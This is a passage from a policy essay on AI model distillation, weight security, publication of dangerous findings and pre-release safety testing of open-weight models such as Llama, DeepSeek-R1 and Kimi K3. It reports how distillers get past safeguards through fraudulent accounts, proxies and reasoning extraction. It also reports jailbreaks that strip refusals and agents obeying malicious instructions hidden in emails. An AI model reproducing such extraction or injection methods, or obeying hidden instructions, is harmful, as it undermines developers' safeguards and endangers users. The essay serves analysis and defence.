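A rival can collect a model's reasoning transcripts, the working it writes out before it answers, as well as the answers themselves. Transcripts are more useful for training because they show how the teacher divided up a problem, checked its work and corrected mistakes, so some developers show users only a summary. A rival can also have the teacher write practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts, and those grades serve as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

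Early distillation passed on style much better than knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with at most 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated these models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's own, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks their training data did not cover well. A much larger model starts with more knowledge and can probably make better use of such training.

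A student model should also learn little about tasks that the teacher model refuses to do. The Decoder gives this as the reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building browser exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so transcripts from Claude would contain few examples of such work. The testers had switched off the American models' system safeguards, so the benchmark measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have reached. The explanation is plausible, but K3 may have lagged for other reasons, such as less computing power or less training on security.

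Companies with models to protect think distillation can pass on abilities that the training examples don't directly teach. OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a student model trained on harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks. It has begun to study this by training several students from the same pretrained model, some only on what users normally see and others also on the teacher's exact reasoning. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its own research found that distillation can help a model towards dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the transcripts contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over to almost every task.

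If that is right, a classifier that blocks dangerous questions protects the hosted model but only partly protects against its copies. Someone distilling the model can also leave its refusals out of the training data.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says Chinese laboratories reach the model through proxy services that resell access from large networks of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it said it had since disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, on a much larger scale.

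| Company | When Anthropic published the count | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for a student's answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | September 2026, for May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning transcripts |
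| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning transcripts, software engineering, long tasks |

An exchange is one request and its answer. The counts do not show how many exchanges ended up in anyone's training data.

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter dated June 10. In it, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The September count covers some of the same period, so the two figures cannot be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May or later, the September count includes another 122 million. If those all came in the eight weeks to the end of July, they averaged about 2.2 million a day, against 0.6 million a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after that period, or Anthropic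 later identified traffic that it had missed.

Anthropic says it attributes each campaign to a company with high confidence, based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's account is detailed for a corporate accusation, but Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product.

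In the September account, Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers. If so, anyone who tests such a company's model through its own service could unknowingly be measuring Claude, so testers should repeat important results on the downloaded weights.

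The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter or, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), on the September report. The Chinese government did respond after the White House made its own accusation. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models, although it also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

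### How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3

On July 22, six days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not publish the information. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

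The dates limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Because of the June suspension, Moonshot had at most about 18 days with Fable before presenting K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and it would almost certainly have finished most of the training by then. Fable's answers could still have improved K3 in the last stage of training, and MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a prepared company can move fast. Anthropic says that one distillation case involved a model from its newest class, but does not name the company at that point. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more because they had been available for much longer.

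Some outside evidence supports the view that K3 learned from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But the internet contains a lot of such text, so the finding cannot show whether Moonshot collected it covertly or how much K3 gained from it.

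Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. In his July post, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Neither statement includes a measurement of distillation's effect. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the transcripts, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

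Anthropic's new defences may provide a rough test of how much distillation helps open models keep up. If it helps a lot and the defences work, open models should fall further behind in the months after October 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, either distillation mattered less than Anthropic thinks or the distillers have found another source of model outputs.

### Why extraction is hard to detect

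A single distillation request can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The developer can recognise the campaign only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. Proxy services make detection harder by mixing in unrelated customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Bans have limited effect because new accounts replace the old ones. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group.

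Anthropic says that laboratories also buy transcripts from resellers, who save conversations with American models without telling their users. This is even harder to detect, because the requests come from people using the models for real work and show no unusual pattern. The laboratory that trains on the transcripts may not have sent any requests itself.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic restricted how reasoning can move between accounts, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and imposed bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests on persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*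 reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

OpenAI reports an even larger improvement in its own automated test, in which attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% reduction in attacks, and that the figure covers only the company's own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Even after a 99% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would yield about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Those exchanges could still be useful, as Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges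 than the campaigns had collected.

The defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could mean up to 100,000 a day on a service that handled 100 million. According to Anthropic's support pages, new API accounts using several recent models can no longer edit the context around Claude's reasoning mid-conversation, which some developers did for legitimate reasons. Limiting who can use a model works better. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

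Governments have not filled the gap. In April 2026 Kratsios issued a memorandum asking companies and agencies to share more information about distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the memorandum as a new stage in American technology controls. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune in June that US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions against the laboratories it accuses of distillation. Sanctions might deter future campaigns, but K3's weights are already public.

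### The worked example with a chance of escape

Let q be the chance that a dangerous capability in a hosted model gets out through a leak, theft or distillation. If it does, the harm lasts 24 months, as it would after publication. Otherwise the developer ends the harm within one month.

expected months of harm = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 24 = 1 + 23q

Putting this into the earlier formula for the net result of testing, in millions of dollars, gives:

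net result of testing = 0.3 × (1 + 23q) − 2 = 6.9q − 1.7

| Chance of escape (q) | Expected months of harm | Net result of testing (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −1.7 |
| 10% | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 12.5 | +1.8 |
| 100%, the same as publishing | 24 | +5.2 |

If theft is the only route considered, testing breaks even at the one-in-four chance given earlier. With three routes, each can be less likely than that. For example, if the chance of a leak is 3%, of theft 10% and of successful distillation 15%, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 26%.

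The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the monthly damage is 20 million dollars instead of 10 million, testing pays once q passes 10%. If a copy does only half as much harm as a published model, because a thief keeps it secret or a student model learned only part of the ability, q has to pass about 52%. If anyone could download an equally capable model after six months, testing would not pay even if escape were certain, because the calculation would be the same as for an open release with a six-month lag.

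Because nobody has noticed the harmful capability in the example, distillation is more dangerous than The Decoder's explanation of K3 suggests. Classifiers block the dangers the developer knows about, so they would not stop distillers from collecting examples of this one. If the developer later discovers the capability and adds a filter on its servers but leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who then steals the weights gets the capability without the filter.

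### Testing earlier and securing the weights first

Someone can steal a model as soon as training has produced the file, which may be months before the public sees it. If the chance of theft is 1% a month, the total chance is 11% after a year and 21% after two. A test shortly before launch comes too late for a model that has already been stolen. Developers would have to test at intervals during training, and again before giving a new model to their own staff or connecting it to tools. These tests would also cover models that are never released, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion.

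Better security may be worth as much as the test. If a developer could cut q from 30% to 10% by protecting its weights properly, the expected loss in the example would fall from 3.95 million dollars to 1.65 million, a saving of 2.3 million. The test alone would have reduced the expected loss by 2.4 million. Security also protects against dangers that the test would miss, and one investment covers every model on the same servers. A developer with good enough security might reasonably test its hosted models less, but this argument doesn't apply to a model whose weights it is about to publish.

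Security has to be in place before training starts, when the developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. Evidence from smaller models and tests of half-trained versions can improve that estimate. A cautious rule would allow a training run only if the developer's security was strong enough for the model's expected capabilities. For example, a developer that expected a model to help novices make biological weapons, and could stop criminals but not a state from stealing it, would have to improve its defences first or train a less capable model. An outside team could check compliance by trying to break in before the run begins.

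## Published techniques and announced capabilities

Even if a developer keeps its weights completely secure, others can learn how it made them when its researchers publish papers or its engineers move to other companies. Rivals also learn from its announcements what they could achieve, and the developer cannot take any of this information back.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines this kind of danger as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He catalogues such hazards without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his paper does not settle what anyone should publish. It does help to separate three things that a publication can disclose:

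- A working method is a general procedure that a skilled reader can apply to new cases, such as a way of training a model to reason.
- A specific flaw or recipe is ready to use. One of Bostrom's examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- The bare news that something is possible contains no instructions. Bostrom still counts it as a hazard, because a demonstration that a nuclear bomb works makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one.

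Bostrom adds that known facts can become more dangerous when people draw attention to them. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and must search for an effective one. A public debate among experts about a society's worst weakness can shorten that search.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosure most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The table applies this idea to the three kinds of disclosure.

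| Disclosure | Who gains most | What can limit the harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| News that something is possible | Teams that could nearly do it already | Very little |
| A working method | Teams with the skill and money to apply it | Controls on what the method requires, such as computing power or materials |
| A specific flaw or recipe | People with little skill | A repair, if one exists |

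### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to help defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can receive it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection than it seems to.

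Other fields lack some or all of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths were furious, because building owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software. Their example is a fraud in which criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited the useful habit of recognising people by their voices, which no update can remove. Software that detects fake speech might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary phone calls and deal with its false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a published detector.

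Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and could often discover a useful defensive insight without reading about it, but many wrongdoers could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing.

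AI models that can hack, which barely existed in 2020, complicate the comparison with software disclosure. A software maker can repair each flaw such a model finds, but the model can then find another. Experience with disclosure is therefore useful for deciding how to handle those flaws, but much less useful for deciding whether to publish the model's weights or training method.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject an excuse that resembles the marginal-risk reply. Researchers sometimes say that their paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This would stop groups from using each other as an excuse, though a researcher who holds back a paper still cannot make others do the same.

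### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 tested how much time a developer can gain by withholding weights. In February 2019 the company described the model in a paper but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles. Readers therefore knew what the model could do and much of how it was built, but did not have the weights of the larger versions.

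In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the largest model, about three months before OpenAI released the original. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI's longer wait, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. The comparison is weak because developers can often patch a program within a month, but they can't fix the public's willingness to believe a news article.

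The students' success shows that withholding weights gains little time once capable readers have the method. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, most of whom had neither the skills nor the computing power of two computer scientists at a leading university. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that far fewer people can produce original ideas than can rebuild a model from someone else's paper.

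When OpenAI published the last version in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been unnecessary, or a text generator of that time may not have been much use to propagandists. The lack of evidence does not show that the delay prevented anything. The delay did little harm, though, because the model's benefits were also modest.

### Toxic molecules, bird flu and horsepox

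Scientists in other fields have tried to publish a warning while withholding the details. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the researchers set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors reported the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 but left out details that would have helped someone copy it.

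"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) reported that a model designed to avoid toxic molecules could be made to seek them, but withheld the details needed to repeat the work. A reader with similar software could grasp the idea from one sentence. The additional danger was probably small, since the toxicity scores were only predictions, the team made none of the molecules, and governments control many of the ingredients needed to make them. The warning had some value, because the researchers admitted that they had never seriously considered this use of their own work. They suggested that developers offer such models through an API, which would let them see how people used the models.

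In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. An American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the results without the methods. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting then favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the health officials and scientists who needed them. The American board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

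Fouchier had described his result at a conference before the board reviewed it, so the board could withhold only the method. It had no agreed standard for doing so and no safe way to share the method. The US government later introduced a policy of reviewing such research at the funding stage, before there are results to withhold.

A similar dispute followed when David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Evans said that the work could lead to a better vaccine and would settle whether such a reconstruction was possible. Critics thought that showing it was possible was dangerous. Defenders replied that scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002, so the principle was not new. *PLOS ONE* published the paper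 in 2018 after its own review. By then Evans had reported his success to the World Health Organization and newspapers had covered it, so refusing to publish would have kept only the method secret.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 gave other AI developers information they could use. The company said the model worked through a problem at length before answering, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how it had set up the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position.

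DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a detailed paper. Its researchers had given an existing model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers without supplying examples of human reasoning. During this training, the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. To produce R1, they added further stages that made the reasoning easier to read and the model more useful for ordinary tasks. They also listed two approaches that had not worked for them.

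Some of this was clearly DeepSeek's own work. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot described a similar method in the same week that DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that several companies were close to developing such methods.

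OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of distillation from its models. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much o1's announcement sped up the work, but its charts must at least have reassured anyone deciding where to use computing power.

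R1's training method spread faster than the news about o1 had. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the main effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. DeepSeek also trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's answers, which greatly improved their reasoning. Tests run when the Qwen and Llama weights were released could not have measured this improvement.

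Bostrom foresaw a version of this problem in military research. If secrets leak faster as a country's lead grows, hurrying may only speed up its rivals too, so he suggests that a country with a comfortable lead may be safer if it advances slowly. An AI company would find this advice hard to follow, since it has to show customers and investors what its newest model can do.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in their own programs and in shared open-source code before attackers had comparable models. It offered up to 100 million dollars of free use. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries,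 many of them in power, water and healthcare.

Thinking Machines compares the project with the private warning that security researchers give a software maker. The comparison fits the individual flaws, and companies repairing their own code had impressive early results. By May 22, when Anthropic published a first progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

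Open-source software has been repaired much more slowly. Many projects depend on volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to report flaws less quickly because they could not keep up. The published totals are easy to confuse because they are counts of different things.

| What was counted | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to open-source projects by May 22 | 530 | 75 |
| Flaws of any severity reported to open-source projects by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 |
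| Everything the models had flagged by November 2, set against fixes in the public ledger | 37,966 | 217 |
| Verified flaws found by partners and by Anthropic's own scans, announced in October | Over 134,000 | Over 9,300 patches |

The figure of 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated it for a wider audience. Comparing it with the 37,966 flagged items makes the project look worse than it was, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repairs among the flaws reported to maintainers, or about 12%, which is a fairer measure but still low. In May the company expected many more patches soon, but the share of reported flaws with a known fix has not visibly risen since, although the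 May figure covers only serious flaws.

The October totals are larger and harder to check. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that they are based on a survey of 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

Some critics doubt that the reported flaws are real, as well as doubting the repairs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and had yet to assess nine others. Anthropic's figure of 94% genuine findings covers only those that outside security firms had reviewed, and it includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers chose not to fix. The curl reports came from a newer scanning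 service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so both figures can be right.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, and it concludes that the company probably exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if the project were working, because defenders would have fixed the flaws first.

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the unusually large gain that AISI measured.

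The head start was short. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, and the recall came three days after that. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027.

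The project has since moved towards helping people who have no security team. In August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive the results but do not use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Since October, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws have been able to apply to use the company's strongest models for defensive work. This partly addresses Sanfilippo's complaint that volunteers were left out, though finding more flaws will not help volunteers who already have too many to fix.

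### Reviewing a discovery that others may soon make

Review before publication is most useful when defenders can finish their work before somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose that each of m research groups has a chance p of making it in any month, and that defenders need t months. If the groups work independently, the chance that the discovery stays secret for long enough is

(1 − p)^(m × t)

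With p at 5%, which is an invented figure, the results are as follows.

| Groups that could find it | Two months, to patch a program | Eighteen months, to prepare a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | 13% | Almost zero |

Reviewers can therefore do almost nothing about a biological discovery that 20 laboratories are close to making, though they can do a lot about a software flaw that few people are looking for. To affect the biological discovery, they would have to step in before the research began, as American funding agencies have tried to do since the H5N1 dispute.

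An announcement can make a method less likely to stay secret, even if the method itself is unpublished. If news of one group's success leads the other five to look harder and raises each one's monthly chance of finding the method from 5% to 15%, the same formula gives a 20% chance that it stays secret for two months, down from 60%. A group that wants to give defenders time should delay the announcement as well as the details.

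Real groups do not find flaws independently. Two companies that run similar AI models on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws in the same week. VulnCheck thinks it can already see rediscovery in Anthropic's records, where entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. But *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase shows that its models kept finding the same bugs, not that outsiders had found them too.

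### Publishing the results of danger tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities produces information that could help someone misuse it. If a company reports that an open-weight model beat experts at one difficult step in a biological task, a potential misuser learns which model to download and what to ask it. The same report about a hosted model helps much less, because the misuser still has to get past the provider's safeguards. Developers therefore need to take the most care when publishing test results for models that anyone can download, but those are also the results outsiders most need to see.

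Keeping everything secret would be worse, because health agencies and software makers could not prepare for abilities they had not heard about, and nobody could check a company's claim that its model was safe to publish. A sensible policy would publish the scores, the testers' assumptions and the result that would have stopped the release. Only vetted reviewers would see the data used to train the model for harmful tasks, the successful answers and the step at which the model helped. The H5N1 dispute suggests that somebody should choose those reviewers before the first difficult case.

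Rival developers probably learn the most from announcements about hosted models. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it attributed the model's hacking ability to its strong general coding and reasoning skills, from which competitors could infer that they might gain the same ability by improving those skills. In October it announced that an unreleased research model had built working attacks on five widely used systems, including Chrome, Windows and Linux. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that fixes were available beforehand and that there is no evidence anyone has independently repeated the tests. The fixes address those particular flaws, but the news will encourage other companies to pursue the same ability.

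Anthropic's handling of individual flaws suggests one way to be accountable without disclosing too much. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the report has not changed. This partly answers Schneier's objection, since it shows that the report existed on a certain date, though not that the flaw is serious. Developers could do the same with their safety thresholds, which would help with METR's complaint that OpenAI kept its biology thresholds to itself. A developer would add random text to the threshold, so that nobody could guess the number by trying every possibility, and publish the hash before testing. An auditor could later check that the developer had not moved the threshold after seeing the score.

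## The testing behind Llama, DeepSeek and later open releases

An auditor can hold a developer to a release rule only if the developer has one and has run the tests. Before releasing a leading open-weight model, some developers have run studies with human volunteers, while others have published nothing about dangerous abilities. The table compares five releases. The third column includes only results about weapons or hacking that were public by the day the weights came out.

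| Model | Weights published | Dangerous-ability tests public by then | Outside testers beforehand | Hosted access before the weights | What outsiders found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 23, 2024 | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | Weapons specialists worked on Meta's own study | None | A public tool removed the refusals of the related Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes |
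| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | None | None named | None, though a preview of a similar model had been online for two months | An updated version complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | None | None named | None reported | Hacking ability level with a leading closed model four months older |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Due by July 27, 2026 | Hacking | The British and American government institutes | 11 days | It solved an attack scenario that had defeated earlier open models |
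| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 28, 2026 | Hacking scores from Z.ai itself | Selected security partners | 14 days | It built working browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview |

### Llama

Meta published its test results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper released with the weights. Meta had run two studies of how much the model helped volunteers.

In the study on biological and chemical weapons, pairs of volunteers had six hours to write a plan for a fictional attack, including how to obtain the materials, make the weapon and deliver it. Some pairs had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. One group of pairs could use only the internet, while the other group also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read documents and run code. Specialists graded the plans, and the pairs with the model did not score significantly better.

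For the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. Each volunteer tried one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither group got significantly further with the model.

The hacking study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the model raised novices' success from 30% to 45%. With 31 novices, the study would miss that increase about three times in four if the two stages are treated as separate samples. However, the volunteers had already practised on one challenge when they got the model, which should have made it look more helpful than it was, so finding no effect is somewhat reassuring. The weapons study tested only planning on paper.

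Meta did not report training the model for harm before release. Casper and colleagues found this step only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta's test results therefore apply to the model roughly as shipped, with useful tools attached.

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which describes when the company would withhold a model. It lists catastrophic scenarios, such as a model that automatically breaks into a well-defended company network, or one that finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would help significantly but not be sufficient alone, Meta would limit access to a small group of experts until it had reduced the risk.

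Because of the word "uniquely", the rule covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. Whether the framework would ever stop a release may therefore depend on what Meta's least careful competitor has already released.

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was the first major test of the framework. In the model card, a short document published with a model, Meta said it had tested whether the models could help with weapons or automate hacking, and that they did not introduce a plausible risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. Meta did not give the scores or describe the studies in as much detail as it had for Llama 3.1. Although outsiders had a clearer rule than before, they had less evidence that Meta had applied it properly.

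Three months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence. In 2026 Meta has been more selective about which models it opens. Safety may be part of the reason, but Meta spends so much on training that it also has a commercial reason to stop giving its best model to competitors.

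### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's paper on R1 described the training in detail but reported no test of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. DeepSeek had given R1 some refusal training, which it mentioned to explain a low score on Chinese factual questions. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

Outsiders began testing R1's safeguards within days of its release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent it 50 harmful prompts using an automated jailbreaking method, and it refused none of them. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that R1 had done worse than any other model in the company's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think R1 was literally dangerous yet.

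DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights, alongside the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. It rated the model's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. R1 did much better with the filters DeepSeek uses on its hosted service, but these do not come with the weights. The evaluation mostly measured whether R1 answered harmful requests and did not establish how much the answers would help an attacker.

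CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models later that month. R1-0528, an updated version from May, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The second finding matters more to ordinary users than to criminals, because an attacker could take over a business's agent by sending it an email.

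R1's weak safeguards probably did little harm, because the model was poor at hacking. In a comparison that CAISI published with its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, R1 solved 16.7% of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. GPT-5, a closed model released seven months after R1, solved 73.5%. If DeepSeek had tested R1's hacking ability before release, it would very likely have published the weights anyway. But DeepSeek gave the public no evidence at the time that this ability was limited, and the good outcome does not justify skipping the test.

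The same comparison shows that further training can make an earlier test of a model out of date. R1-0528 solved 35.5% of the Cybench challenges, more than twice as many as R1. DeepSeek built R1-0528 on the same base model as R1 and improved it only through further training.

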